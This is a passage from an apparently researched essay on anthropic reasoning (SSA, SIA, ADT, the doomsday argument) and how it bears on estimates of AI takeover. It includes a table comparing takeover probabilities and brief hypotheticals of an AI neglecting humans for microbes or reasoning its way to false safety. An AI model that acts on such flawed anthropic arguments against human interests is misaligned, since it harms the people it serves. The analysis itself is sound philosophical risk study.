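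Yet SSA encourages this confusion, as the first section's example of the exploding star shows. In a similar case from Carlsmith, someone who uses SSA and firmly intends to create a great many people unless a rolling boulder swerves around a puppy should expect the boulder to swerve. An AI that reasoned this way might believe that simply resolving to limit the number of AIs would protect it. This is a good reason to find out how AI systems handle such arguments, but it doesn't suggest that they are in danger.

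The contributor also worried that SIA could lead an AI to neglect humans for the sake of microbes. The AI might start with only a minute probability that microbes are conscious, but there are so many of them that SIA would make it nearly certain that they are. This argument fails if SIA counts only observers in the AI's own situation. No microbe is weighing up the argument, so the number of such observers is the same whether or not microbes are conscious.

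### Arguing from a typical place in the universe

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, relies on the Copernican principle, the assumption that humanity is not special in the universe. If an AI could take over Earth and go on to consume ever more energy, the same should have happened in countless other places, and astronomers should see stars suddenly dimming or brightening, but they don't. The post concludes that some limit stops growth within the next five to seven orders of magnitude of energy use, and that there is no particular reason to expect an AI takeover.

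This argument assumes that civilisations like ours are common, but it needs no rule about observers. Commenters objected to that assumption. The lack of any sign of aliens is at least as good a reason to think that we are alone as to doubt that hostile AIs spread visibly. The arithmetic is the same as for conscious AIs. Someone 90% sure that other civilisations are common, and 50% sure that hostile AIs spread visibly, should lower the second figure to 9% after seeing no sign of aliens. Someone only 10% sure that other civilisations are common should lower it to 47%.

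A civilisation that kept control of its AI could also spread, so the silence does not help distinguish safe AI from dangerous AI either. One commenter said the argument deserved no weight. Another noted that the best catalogue of individual stars covers only about 1% of the Milky Way, and that astronomers have searched few of those stars for the waste heat of large machines. The author conceded that some unknown filter may lie ahead but saw no sign that it would be AI, which is close to the point Grace made in 2010.

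### One estimate under six treatments

These writers use different starting points, so it helps to put a single estimate through all the rules. In the first section's example, there is a 10% chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live and a 90% chance of 200 trillion. For the purpose of illustration, split the 10% into three outcomes:

- a 4% chance of an extinction that leaves no successors, such as an engineered disease might cause
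- a 3% chance that AI kills everyone and goes on to produce 200 trillion machine minds
- a 3% chance that humans peacefully hand over to 200 trillion machine descendants

The table shows how these figures change. Its simulation row assumes that every surviving civilisation, human or machine, runs 1,000 simulations of people in our situation.

| Rule | Only 200 billion humans | AI kills everyone | Peaceful handover |
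|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| SSA, humans only | 99.1% | 30% | 30% |
| SSA, AI minds included | 97.8% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| SIA | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| SIA with simulations | 6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| ADT, caring about total welfare | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| ADT, caring about average human welfare | believes 10%, bets as if 99.1% | believes 3%, bets as if 30% | believes 3%, bets as if 30% |

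If its reference class includes only humans, the doomsday argument makes an AI takeover ten times as likely. It does the same for a peaceful handover to machines, because both outcomes limit the number of humans. Anyone who cites the argument for a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone therefore has to accept an equal chance that humanity will choose machines as its successors.

If a person could have been an AI mind, the risk of a takeover nearly disappears. A future with 200 trillion machines then makes our position as surprising as one with 200 trillion humans, so almost all the probability moves to an extinction that leaves neither humans nor machines. The result resembles Pereira's. The chance of a takeover is about 400 times higher in the SSA row that excludes AI minds than in the row that includes them, and the rows differ in no other way.

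The SIA row with simulations describes the fate of the unsimulated civilisation. Under these assumptions we would be 99.9% sure of living in a simulation, and our fate would depend on the people running it.

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) does not revise the probabilities, but someone who uses it and cares about the average welfare of humans bets like a believer in doomsday, for the reason Armstrong gave with his coupons. If the average included machines, the bets would match the second SSA row instead.

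Someone unsure of the rules might still give some weight to a small chance that SSA is right. If they put 80% weight on SIA and 20% on SSA for humans only, the chance of a small human total rises from 10% to 28%. That is a large change from a rule they think is probably wrong, and it is the best argument for not ignoring doomsday reasoning altogether. But the estimate for AI takeover is less stable. Splitting the 20% evenly between the two SSA rows moves it from 3% to about 5%, and there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

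### Carlsmith's case for SIA

The confident replies to the doomsday argument mostly rely on SIA, and Carlsmith gives the most sustained defence of it in this literature. He argues partly from problems with SSA, such as the swerving boulder. For another, suppose you are the only person in existence, and a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet will create a million more people if it lands tails. Under SSA you should be almost certain of heads, because on tails you would probably have been one of the others. He also objects to reference classes, because it is unclear what it means to say that you "could have been" someone else in the class.

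The positive argument uses Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that researchers wake her on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands. She should then divide her confidence equally among four possibilities, heads or tails on either day. If they rule out the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, the other three remain equally likely, so the probability of tails is two-thirds. SIA gives the same answer to the original puzzle, where she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads.

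By the same reasoning, if tails brings a million awakenings, Beauty should be almost certain of tails. The Presumptuous Philosopher makes the same inference about theories of the universe. Carlsmith concludes that the same reasoning produces both the answers people like and the answers they dislike, so any better theory will probably be presumptuous somewhere too. He claims only that, without a better alternative, this is a bullet "we should consider biting".

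He also does not offer SIA as a way to restore the ordinary picture of the future, since it favours a late filter and simulations. SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite, but it stops working in an infinite universe. If God creates one infinite set of copies of you on heads and two such sets on tails, SIA has no clear way to compare the two outcomes.

In the usual version of the simulation argument, you ask which of many similar people you are. But if future simulators can only guess at the details of our time, none of the people they create will have exactly the books on your shelf, so looking at the shelf seems to show that you are not one of them. Carlsmith finds a different version more forceful. For every world in which an unsimulated person sees those books, there is a similar world in which a simulated person does, and you have no strong reason to think the second kind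 much less likely. This version depends on judgements about which worlds are similar and how probable they are beforehand, and people disagree about those far more than they do about counting.

Some readers urged him to consider a theory that combines anthropics with the universal distribution, which gives more prior probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can generate. In estimating which observer you are, the theory gives more weight to observers whose location takes less code to specify. It can handle infinitely many observers, because their weights can shrink fast enough to add up to one. In a separate essay he saw a serious drawback in the theory's implication that, of two people with identical experiences, you are more likely to be the one who is easier to locate, which he called "soul magnetism". He also doubted that anyone knows what the theory implies, because nobody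 can say which programs are shortest and the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of computer.

*Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023) presents Carlsmith's practical conclusion, which he calls wisdom longtermism. He argues that people should aim for a wiser and more capable civilisation that can work out such questions, and keep their options open until then. This supports work on making AI safe, since a disaster would prevent such a civilisation from arising. The argument uses no anthropic estimate of how likely the disaster is.

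### Shops, wolves and marbles

A commenter on the LessWrong post about people who ask early offered an analogy. You enter a shop where each customer takes a numbered ticket, and yours is number 20. You don't know when the shop closes. The commenter asked whether a low number should make you expect the shop to close soon.

Suppose you hold ticket number 20 in a shop, in a town where half the shops serve 100 customers before closing and half serve 10,000. How sure you should be that your shop is small depends on how you were given the ticket. If somebody chose a shop at random and then one of its tickets at random, ticket 20 is 100 times as likely to come from a small shop, so you should be 99% sure that yours is small. If somebody chose you at random from all the customers in town, you should be only 50% sure, because every shop has exactly one customer with ticket 20. The first procedure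 gives the doomsday result and the second gives the SIA result, but nobody carried out either one when you were born.

The post objects that until humanity has died out, nobody can draw a random person from all the humans who will ever live, so the doomsday argument starts from an invalid prior. This goes too far, because in Leslie's emerald example it would be sensible to bet on being one of the people of the later century even if they had not been born yet, as long as the plan to hand out the emeralds was certain to go ahead. But the post is right that the argument depends on an imagined draw, and that the choice of draw decides the result.

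Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes this central to a general criticism, arguing that the puzzles have nothing special to do with observers. The same uncertainty arises with green balls when nobody specifies how one was picked, and statisticians have studied such problems for decades. If a forest holds a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten, a wolf you happen to spot is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack. But if the forest holds only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and somebody promised to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing it.

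Burock argues that SIA applies the first kind of reasoning to a case of the second kind. On this view, only one universe exists and you were bound to observe yourself in it, so your existence cannot favour the more populous theory. Similarly, scientists comparing two theories about how many marbles exist would not settle the question by pointing to a marble in the room.

This argument is persuasive about marbles, but it assumes that you were bound to exist, which defenders of SIA deny. Olum's experimenter who draws volunteers from a pool also creates only one group, and everyone agrees that being picked is evidence for the larger one. People can find evidence about a universe that is already settled, just as they can about how a tossed coin landed.

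Burock also argues that a reference class of identical experiences makes no sense, because probability needs outcomes that can be told apart and a thousand indistinguishable marbles count as one. The prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon are a counterexample. They cannot tell their situations apart from inside their cells, but someone in the corridor can count ninety blue doors, and if every prisoner bets that their own door is blue, ninety win.

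The criticism is strongest when applied to AI. If an observer is anything that takes in information and updates a model of itself, the class includes simple robots and car navigation systems. If an observer must have something more, such as consciousness, nobody has a theory that predicts how many there will be. Burock notes that a language model with sensors could replace the observer in every anthropic puzzle without changing the logic. So there is no principled way to choose between the two SSA rows in the table, which differ by a factor of 400 on the question that matters most here.

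### A modest factor of a thousand

Brewer and colleagues are much more willing to calculate. Their rule keeps the doomsday effect because its likelihood for a total of N humans is proportional to 1/N, as under SSA. It also gives 99.1% when applied to the estimates above. They describe the 1/N factor as modest and expect strong prior information to outweigh it. Their example is the last survivor of a worldwide calamity. By the same rule, she should infer that few people lived before her, but in practice she would know so much about history that the inference would hardly matter.

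We know much less about the future than she would about the past. A factor of 1,000 is modest only if the prior odds in favour of the long future are far more than 1,000 to 1, and no forecast of the next few centuries can justify such odds. If the rule is right, it greatly changes estimates of humanity's prospects.

Brewer and colleagues hold that the choice of reference class matters little here too, because calculations for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* answer different questions. The wider class gives a higher birth rank and a more hopeful forecast for that class. The table partly supports their view, since including machines hardly changes the probability of a small human total, which is 99.1% in one row and 97.8% in the other.

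The choice of reference class matters enormously for AI takeover. Their condition that the class must be at least as large as the question seems to require including machines whenever the question is about machines. The doomsday argument would then count heavily against a takeover by AIs that go on to multiply. They do not draw this conclusion. They say we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether language models are conscious, because a reference class is the set of things you can represent. Their future theory of reference classes would have to establish whether a person can represent machines that do not exist yet.

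### Who changed an estimate

Overconfidence would matter most if people had changed their estimates of AI risk, or their plans, because of these arguments. Few have said that they did. The clearest case is still Hanson's 2010 announcement that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk, but he based the change on SIA and the Great Filter, without any reference to AI. Pereira lowered the probability of superintelligence. One author who is not too worried about an AI catastrophe relies on the assumption that our place in the universe is typical and on a general distrust of expert forecasts. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* reports that people have cited the doomsday argument for a high probability of doom, but does not name any of them.

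Most of the others were exploring these ideas. The EA Forum contributor who set out the discount for distant lives did not apply it, and Gwern was joking. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that working through the subject had made him less inclined to believe in an early doom. Cotra became less eager to commit everything to longtermism but did not change her view of AI. Gwern's count of 44 mentions in 16 years suggests that the doomsday argument was never a large part of how people on LessWrong discussed the future.

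Published estimates also suggest that forecasters were not applying the doomsday argument. The simple doomsday calculation would have raised a 10% risk estimate to nearly 99%. Bostrom, who knew the argument better than almost anyone, gave a total risk of at least 25% in 2002 and declined to apply it. This evidence is limited because forecasters often give a figure without explaining it, and an argument can affect someone's outlook without appearing in their stated reasoning.

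In the LessWrong discussion about whether the doomsday argument makes work on existential risk pointless, almost no one who replied thought it did. One commenter estimated that about 40% of the scientists who have analysed the argument accept some version of it, and concluded that the other 60% were reason enough to continue the work. Another called the argument nonsense and said there were plenty of good reasons for the work without it.

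The charge of overconfidence has more force against how people took up arguments from one another. The anthropic shadow argument spread for over a decade before Thomas showed in 2024 that survivors can trust their records, and some readers then admitted that they had taken the argument for granted. Carlsmith came across a similar case while writing about the universal distribution. Readers had taken a 2011 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as support for one of the theory's main assumptions. When Christiano explained that he did not straightforwardly hold that assumption, someone present exclaimed that their whole worldview had been based on misreading him.
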